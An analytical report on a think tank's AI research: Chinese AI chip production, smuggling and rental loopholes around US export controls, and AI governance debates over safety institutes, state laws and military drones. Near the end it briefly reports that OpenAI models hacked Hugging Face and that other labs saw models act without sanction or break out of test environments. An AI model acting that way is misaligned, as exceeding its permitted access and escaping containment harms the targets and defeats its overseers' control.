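Allen was more worried about Huawei than about DeepSeek, because a China that could make its own AI chips in quantity would no longer need Nvidia's. Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two pieces of silicon, called dies, each of which is an Ascend 910B. SMIC cuts these dies from wafers 300 millimeters across. Each die covers 665.61 square millimeters, and CSIS counted about 80 per wafer. A source told CSIS that roughly 20 percent of them worked fully, or 16 per wafer.

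Those 16 dies are enough for eight 910Cs. The next step, packaging, joins each pair of dies to high-bandwidth memory. Industry sources said about 75 percent of the units survived this step, which leaves six finished chips per wafer.

The weak point is the 20 percent. The Financial Times reported in February 2025, citing two anonymous people, that the share had risen to about 40 percent. Allen's sources told him this was wrong, and he suggested that the newspaper's sources might have included dies that work at reduced performance. Readers have to choose between two sets of anonymous sources, and the choice doubles the result. SMIC was processing about 20,000 7-nanometer wafers a month and aimed for 50,000 by the end of 2025, which would give:

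| | If 20 percent work | If 40 percent work |
|---|---|---|
| Working dies per wafer | 16 | 32 |
| Finished 910Cs per wafer | 6 | 12 |
| Finished 910Cs per month from 50,000 wafers | 300,000 | 600,000 |

The monthly figures are upper limits because SMIC also makes phone and laptop chips for Huawei and serves other customers, and because Huawei needs enough memory to complete the chips.

SMIC could expand because it had obtained more American equipment. Two smaller chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, had bought machines for depositing, etching and inspecting chip layers after telling US suppliers that they would make only older types of chips. According to Allen's sources, those machines had reached SMIC's advanced factory by early 2025.

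Huawei had also got around the ban on foreign manufacturing. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies for shell companies working for Huawei. SMIC's entire 7-nanometer line would have needed about six months to make that many, at its early 2025 production rate and with 16 working dies per wafer.

The chips were still much worse than Nvidia's. DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C had about 60 percent of an H100's performance when running a finished model and was unattractive for training. Huawei's software was also a handicap, and even Huawei employees called it difficult to use.

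Allen concluded that the controls could still work if the United States prevented large-scale smuggling and kept Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. He expected both to be exceedingly difficult and thought export controls could only slow China's efforts. He wrote that it was unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than a year or two, even with extremely aggressive controls.

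### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration tightened the chip limits, then loosened them. In April 2025 it required a license to sell the H20 to China, which stopped sales, and in July it agreed to grant the licenses. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and in January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. The H200's performance score is more than three times the 4,800 limit that BIS had kept in its 2023 rule.

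Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. One reason may be that Beijing is trying to do without American chips to build up its own industry, as Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes. If so, that weakens the argument, favored by Nvidia, that selling chips to China keeps it dependent. By this time Chinese companies also had other ways to use Nvidia's chips.

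### Megaspeed and the rental market

Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, is the best test so far of Allen's 2022 warning that Chinese cloud companies abroad might smuggle surplus chips home, and of the rule BIS issued in response in 2023.

Megaspeed's rental business is well documented. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports that Grunewald collected. It installed servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal if neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

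It is less clear whether Megaspeed met that condition. Chris McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, cites New York Times reporting that a newly founded Singaporean company took over Megaspeed in November 2023, three weeks after BIS tightened the rule. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, though it had no customers and no experience in the business. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Alibaba became its main customer and reportedly lent it money, with Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. This doesn't prove that Megaspeed was secretly a Chinese company, but it shows that a test based on headquarters can establish little when a new parent company is so cheap to set up.

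Megaspeed denies the smuggling allegation. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia said it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many it had found there. If the 50,000 went to China, the surplus was 37 percent of Megaspeed's purchases, far more than the 10 percent Allen had imagined.

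In November 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List with a presumption of denial, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips. *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that BIS did not state that they had done so. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month, and the board reinstated him on November 23 (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). He testified to the Senate on December 3 that he had probably learned around 2025 that some chips might be reaching China illegally. Senators could not get him to say how many Nvidia chips had gone to Megaspeed.

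Other evidence suggests that smuggling is widespread. In *No Red Flags*, written for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. In the trade statistics they compared, the value of servers that China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records exporting to China. Different counting rules explain part of the gap, because China records goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it first ships them. The figures also include ordinary servers, which are legal. But servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price typical of machines full of AI chips. The data are good evidence of a large indirect trade, though not of its exact size.

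Renting chips, which Allen's 2022 warning did not cover, may have mattered as much as smuggling them. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, BIS began to study the rentals in the summer of 2026, after the Chinese lab Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, which drew attention to them.

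On November 16, BIS announced a remote-access rule whose stated aim is to keep companies from using the cloud to get around limits on physical exports (Haslam 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*). The rule stops Chinese companies from renting large quantities of the chips they are barred from buying. It also requires licenses for exports of AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and tightens the foreign-factory controls that Huawei's shell companies had evaded. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries.

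The controls do not cover sales within the United States, which are not exports, so a Chinese company's American subsidiary can still buy the chips. McGuire suspects that Megaspeed got some of its supply this way, from the US affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur.

### Do the controls build up China's chip industry?

CSIS's most persistent critics of the controls work outside the center. Sujai Shivakumar, Thomas Howell and Charles Wessner write for Renewing American Innovation, a separate program on industrial policy. In *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from April 2025, they agreed that denying China the most advanced chip technology makes sense for national security, but they objected to relying on denial.

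CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from March 2026, reported that Beijing had responded to the controls by spending heavily and ordering state buyers to choose Chinese products. Companies that feared losing their foreign suppliers were also switching on their own. As a result, Chinese AI chips were spreading and local toolmakers were gaining market share. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, from September 2026, Shivakumar, Howell and Wessner concluded that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. They want targeted restrictions together with sustained investment in American innovation. In testimony that year, Wessner called for public money for universities, national laboratories and rare earths, among other things.

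This is a stronger objection than the claim that controls do nothing. A delay is useful only if the United States uses the time, and meanwhile the controls send customers to Chinese suppliers, as critics had warned in September 2022. Allen replied at the time that the other restrictions would keep Chinese chip designers from manufacturing anything. But by March 2025 he was himself reporting millions of dies from TSMC and a growing production line at SMIC.

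Allen gave a different answer on December 2, 2025, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee as a senior adviser to the center, speaking for himself. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025), he conceded that controls had "both helped and hindered" Chinese companies and that the 2018 measures against the telecoms company ZTE had pushed Beijing toward self-reliance. But he argued that China pursues self-reliance whatever Washington does. It came to dominate electric vehicles without any US export controls, and Tesla helped by training local suppliers, who now provide more than 95 percent of the parts for its Shanghai factory and also sell to its competitors. He also cited a 2024 Bernstein Research analysis that expected China to beat its official 2025 targets for chip design and manufacturing but perhaps miss those for equipment and materials. In his reading, technical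 difficulty predicts China's progress better than the severity of the controls does.

The comparison with cars shows that China can catch up without controls, but it cannot rule out that controls speed up the process. Allen acknowledged that such cases do not settle the matter. He was less careful with his other main example, selling nuclear submarines to China. He argued that this would not preserve America's lead in submarines, because China would copy them and keep funding its own shipyards. But the case for selling chips depends on the kind of attachment created by CUDA, the Nvidia software that keeps programmers from switching to other chips, and submarines have no equivalent.

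American companies also lose revenue under the controls. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), a report by the technology policy think tank ITIF, uses a model to predict that lower sales in China would reduce what US chipmakers spend on research. However, CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 American and allied chip companies since 2017 and found no substantial evidence of harm. Allen attributed this to demand moving elsewhere. ASML's chief financial officer had told investors that the company forecasts sales from global demand for wafers, regardless of where the factories are. That explanation holds while demand for AI chips exceeds supply, but losing Chinese sales would hurt more in a slump.

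### Two paths to 2030

Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, has put numbers on the choice. It compares all the AI computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese companies can use, including what they rent. In its first scenario, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent chips from the large American cloud providers. In the second, the United States strictly enforces its limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses. Strict enforcement would double the American advantage in 2027, from 6 times China's computing power to 12 times. By 2030 the result also depends on how fast China's own chip production grows:

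| American advantage in 2030 | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Rentals through US cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

The rows correspond roughly to Allen's first condition and the columns to his second. Strict enforcement more than triples the advantage if Huawei and SMIC struggle, but increases it by much less if they succeed.

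If the critics are entirely right, strict controls cause Chinese production to grow quickly and a deal would keep it slow. Even then, the table shows the United States with 5 times China's computing power in 2030 under either policy. On these figures, the controls do as well as a deal in this worst case and better in any other. The critics could fairly answer that 2030 is an arbitrary endpoint, since a China with a strong chip industry of its own would be better placed in the years after.

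Allen's forecast of a year or two was about AI systems, so it cannot be compared directly with a ratio of computing power. The ratio can be roughly converted into time using another Epoch AI estimate he cited, that the computing resources behind AI grow 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, China would need about 14 months to make up a sixfold gap and 22 months for a seventeenfold one, both within his range. The gap between the best models could be smaller, because Chinese labs can copy American methods and train on the output of American models.

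Rhodium thinks the administration will most likely follow neither path consistently, because fear of Chinese retaliation and rivalries among Trump's advisers will keep it from committing to one. Congress may decide part of the question first. McGuire expects that by the end of 2026 it will pass the MATCH Act, which would ban exports of all ASML's immersion lithography machines to China, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would keep Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months.

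## The center's work on AI governance and military AI

In its chip research, the center treats AI as an advantage that states compete for. It also studies AI governance, specifically what rules governments should set for AI companies and how to make those rules compatible when governments disagree.

### Safety institutes, Japan and the United Nations

In 2023 and 2024, several governments founded AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test the most advanced AI models. Nine countries and the European Union then formed an international network. In October 2024, a month before the network first met, CSIS published *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), in which Allen and Georgia Adamson recommended what it should do. The paper drew on the institutes' public statements and conversations with officials. Most institutes had budgets of around $10 million a year, though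 Britain's had about $65 million, and an established institute had 20 to 30 staff. Kenya and Australia had joined without clearly saying whether they would found institutes.

Allen and Adamson argued that, with so few people, the network should start with a shared research agenda and then agree on how to test models. A common testing method would let governments set stricter or looser limits on the same scale, as they do for cars and aircraft. Without one, a company might have to prove its product safe by a different measure in each country. Allen and Adamson also wanted members to have influence in proportion to their contributions, which would favor the United States and Britain.

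Allen and Adamson argued that safety helps business. In their comparison with cars, brakes let drivers go faster, and carmakers volunteer for the US government's crash-test ratings because safety attracts buyers. The comparison leaves out that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which runs those ratings, also enforces mandatory standards and can order recalls. Among the network's members, only the EU gave its AI office a regulatory role.

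The first meeting was modest, much as they had recommended. Delegates pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against fraud and nonconsensual deepfakes and tested a model in several languages, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). But governments were losing interest in safety as a theme. The United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, as Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta write in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

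Hiroki Habuka, a nonresident fellow at the center, looked at how different national laws could work together. He is a research professor at Kyoto University's law school and a former official of Japan's economy ministry, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Japan’s AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025). In October 2025 he explained Japan's new AI Promotion Act in CSIS's *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action*. The act asks companies to use AI and cooperate with government measures, but contains no penalties. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and advise the companies involved. Existing laws on privacy, copyright and safety still apply.

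Japan has also been rewriting rules that require a person to do a job, such as inspecting equipment by eye. By the end of May 2025 it had revised 7,983 of the 8,162 rules it had targeted. Habuka pointed out that businesses may still hesitate to hand this work to AI, because the revised rules do not specify which systems are good enough or who is liable when one fails.

The EU can punish a company for skipping a required process, such as risk management for a high-risk system. Japan generally acts only after a harmful result. Habuka doesn't consider either approach better and wants international standards that let companies operate under both. His model is the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 countries agreed on common principles and a code of conduct for AI developers. Shared standards would save companies work, but the two approaches differ most in how they deal with disasters. A government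 can reasonably wait for harm when mistakes are small and it can compensate the victims. Most of Habuka's examples, such as hiring and credit scoring, fit that description.

On September 25, 2025, the United Nations launched a much larger forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets annually and is open to every country. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, by Caroli and Matt Mande, compares governments' speeches with their earlier positions. Only the United States opposed the project. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, although Washington had endorsed international AI principles during Trump's first term. China supported the dialogue and condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", which Caroli and Mande took as a reference to the export controls.

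They expected the dialogue to have little immediate effect without the leading AI power, but thought it gave developing countries a voice and China an opening to lead. Events so far have matched their expectations. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that much of the discussion at the dialogue's July 2026 meeting in Geneva concerned the technological gap between the AI superpowers and other countries. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) described Washington and Beijing as moving further apart. Trump again rejected global governance at the UN General Assembly that autumn, as Mehta discussed on an October podcast listed by CSIS.

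### Who should regulate AI in the United States?

Congress has passed no general AI law, so states have passed their own. They considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and enacted more than 100. In an executive order signed on December 11, 2025, Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money, including broadband grants, from states with "onerous" AI laws. Mehta published his objections the next day in CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*.

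The order's supporters want preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) argues that fifty sets of rules could slow the industry's growth. Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Should Preempt Onslaught of State AI Laws* (2025) argues that the laws also get worse, because the few people who understand AI well enough to help write good ones cannot follow hundreds of bills at once. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with money in AI startups, proposes in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that Congress write the rules for the national AI market and states police harmful uses such as fraud.

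Mehta accepted much of this. He called preemption "a worthwhile goal" and pointed to state privacy laws, which already burden small businesses with conflicting requirements. But he objected that the administration was attacking state laws before any federal law existed to replace them. Past practice supports his objection, since Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress does not usually preempt state law without a federal replacement.

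He made four arguments:

- Americans want regulation. In a Gallup poll, 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent put speed first. Overriding state laws would deepen public distrust and so slow the adoption of AI.
- There is no emergency, because little evidence suggests that state laws are holding back AI development.
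- States are useful places to experiment with a technology that nobody yet knows how to regulate.
- The United States cannot ask other countries to harmonize their rules while it has none of its own.

The poll is weaker support than it looks, because a federal law would satisfy those respondents just as well as state laws. Mehta also gave no evidence that distrust slows adoption. His second argument is better, but it could stop holding, since many of the state laws were new in 2025 and he expected fragmentation to become a real problem later.

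In 2026, with no federal law in place, Caroli and Mehta compared six state bills with the EU's code of practice for AI developers, the commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a proposal by the AI company Anthropic. All nine require or encourage developers of the most powerful models to write and publish a safety plan, and to assess and reduce their models' risks. Most of the stricter ideas failed. No current bill includes the "kill switch" from a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and New York dropped a ban on releasing models that pose too high a risk, though Illinois kept compulsory outside audits.

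The laws differ more in what they cover:

| | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations, by a developer with at least $500 million in annual revenue | At least 10²⁵ operations, or any model the EU's AI Office designates |
| Models above the computing threshold, May 2026 | 3 | About 18 |
| Risks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other serious crimes, loss of control over AI | These, plus risks such as mass manipulation and violations of rights |
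| Harm that counts | 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | A single death, or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment |

The model counts come from Epoch AI's estimates and show a problem with the American threshold. The three models above it belong to xAI and OpenAI, but the model that alarmed the White House in April 2026 was Anthropic's Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. By those estimates, the California law would not apply to Anthropic. Epoch AI may lack an estimate for Mythos, so the law could cover more developers than the counts suggest. Caroli and Mehta also want officials to be able to designate dangerous models below the threshold.

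Anthropic chose to give Mythos only to vetted organizations. Caroli and Mehta observed that no authority could have forced it to, and that another company might have decided differently. They argued that only binding law can guarantee such restraint. In June 2026 the administration created only a voluntary arrangement for companies to show the government their models before release. Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft federal law that shared the state laws' basic requirements and would preempt state rules on AI development for three years. The draft is close to the trade Mehta had proposed in December.

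### Drones and the Anthropic dispute

Kateryna Bondar, a fellow at the center, studies how Ukraine and Russia use AI in their war. If the enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot, the drone is usually lost, so both armies have a strong reason to have software do more of the flying and aiming. A drone that steers itself to a target picked by a soldier is less autonomous than one that finds and attacks targets alone. Bondar concluded in a report on Russia's drone industry that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous uncrewed system in combat. She defended the claim on Allen's podcast in April 2026.

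If she is right, any rule against such weapons would come after their first use. That first use is only "likely", because a strike by an autonomous drone can look just like one by a piloted drone, and outsiders seldom get to inspect the software. A second report covers AI in Russia's military command system. On the same podcast, Bondar explained why AI capabilities in warfare "cannot be built, can only be grown", which would give armies that are now fighting an advantage over armies that only buy equipment. She has also written about Iran's drone campaign in the Gulf, and in October 2026 she discussed the Geran, Russia's version of an Iranian attack drone, on the podcast.

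The center treated the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic mainly as news. Allen, who had worked on the Pentagon's AI strategy, devoted a February 2026 podcast to what the standoff meant for military AI. In March he and Mande covered the administration's decision to label Anthropic "a supply chain risk", the company's resulting lawsuits, and what the lawsuits and press reports revealed about the use of its Claude model in the war in Iran. A federal judge later struck down the label, and Mehta discussed the ruling in September in CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*.

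### Mehta's agenda and the summer of 2026

When CSIS appointed Mehta in November 2025, it announced work on three subjects: American competitiveness in data centers, models and applications; AI's effects on workers and the economy; and responsible governance amid "intensifying global competition". CSIS does not mention severe risks from AI systems themselves in that announcement or in its description of the center's focus.

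Several incidents soon led the program to address these risks. In July 2026, OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute also reported unsanctioned behavior by models or breaches of test environments, according to CSIS's *AI Agent Containment Failures*. Between July 9 and September 3, Mehta released ten episodes of the podcast that Allen had founded. Four mention such incidents in their titles. Two are about outside audits of AI companies, two are about Canada's and Japan's efforts to control their own AI, and only one is about the economy.

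The center also held a public event on the incidents on August 24 with the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI). Mehta's paper *Out of Bounds* covers how the government should respond to them. Panelists at the event discussed the limits of current incident reporting, companies' incentives to invest in safety, and who is liable when an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) commits a crime. Competition with China took up less than four minutes of the nearly hour-long discussion, going by the timestamps in CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*. LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold called for mandatory incident reports and the power to investigate serious cases because voluntary reports had "proven insufficient", according to the institute. On September 3, Mehta and his co-host Nicole Errera reviewed a six-day investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, into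 the Hugging Face attack.

This is a clear change from 2024, when Allen and Adamson named AI-assisted bioterrorism among the risks but advised governments to replace "doom and gloom" with a message about trust and innovation. A year later, Caroli and Mande reported that Kratsios had called existential risk an "ideological fixation" but did not assess whether he was right. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the center's most direct treatment of the subject, Caroli and Mehta cite ratings in which the best company scored 34 percent for risk management, and they doubt that even binding versions of today's rules would prevent a catastrophe.

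The center still does far more research on competition between states than on other parts of its agenda. It has produced years of detailed work on chips, using its own sources and calculations, while its work on severe risks relies largely on tests and investigations by others. Rivalry with China has remained a subject as the agenda has broadened. In September 2026, Mehta and Christopher Collins published a report on global AI governance and its implications for that month's summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. The center has produced the least on the economic part of its agenda so far, mostly podcasts and an event on opposition to data centers.

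### Influence and funding

CSIS describes the center as a trusted source for the US government, and its researchers certainly have access to officials. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, explained her plans there in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), and Kratsios came to discuss the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites Allen and Adamson's paper in its notes. None of this shows that a government changed a policy because of the center. The Obernolte-Trahan draft resembles what Mehta wanted, but its main provisions could have come directly from state laws, and many others had asked for a federal standard. The evidence of influence is stronger for Allen's chip work, which The Economist placed at the center of US policymaking.

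CSIS discloses in its reports who funded them. Microsoft funded the 2024 paper on safety institutes. In that paper, Allen and Adamson argued that the institutes are good for companies, and cited Microsoft's membership in the US institute's consortium and its signature on a letter asking Congress to give the institute a basis in law. Microsoft therefore had a public position on the paper's subject. This does not show that it influenced the paper, and readers can check most of the argument against the public documents cited.

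Habuka's report and *Toward a Federal Framework* had no direct sponsor and drew on "general support to CSIS". That phrase does not identify the donors, so readers cannot tell how much of the money came from AI companies or governments. Mehta previously worked at Google and OpenAI, which might raise similar questions, but in *Toward a Federal Framework* he and Caroli argue for binding limits on releasing dangerous models, a policy much of the industry has opposed.
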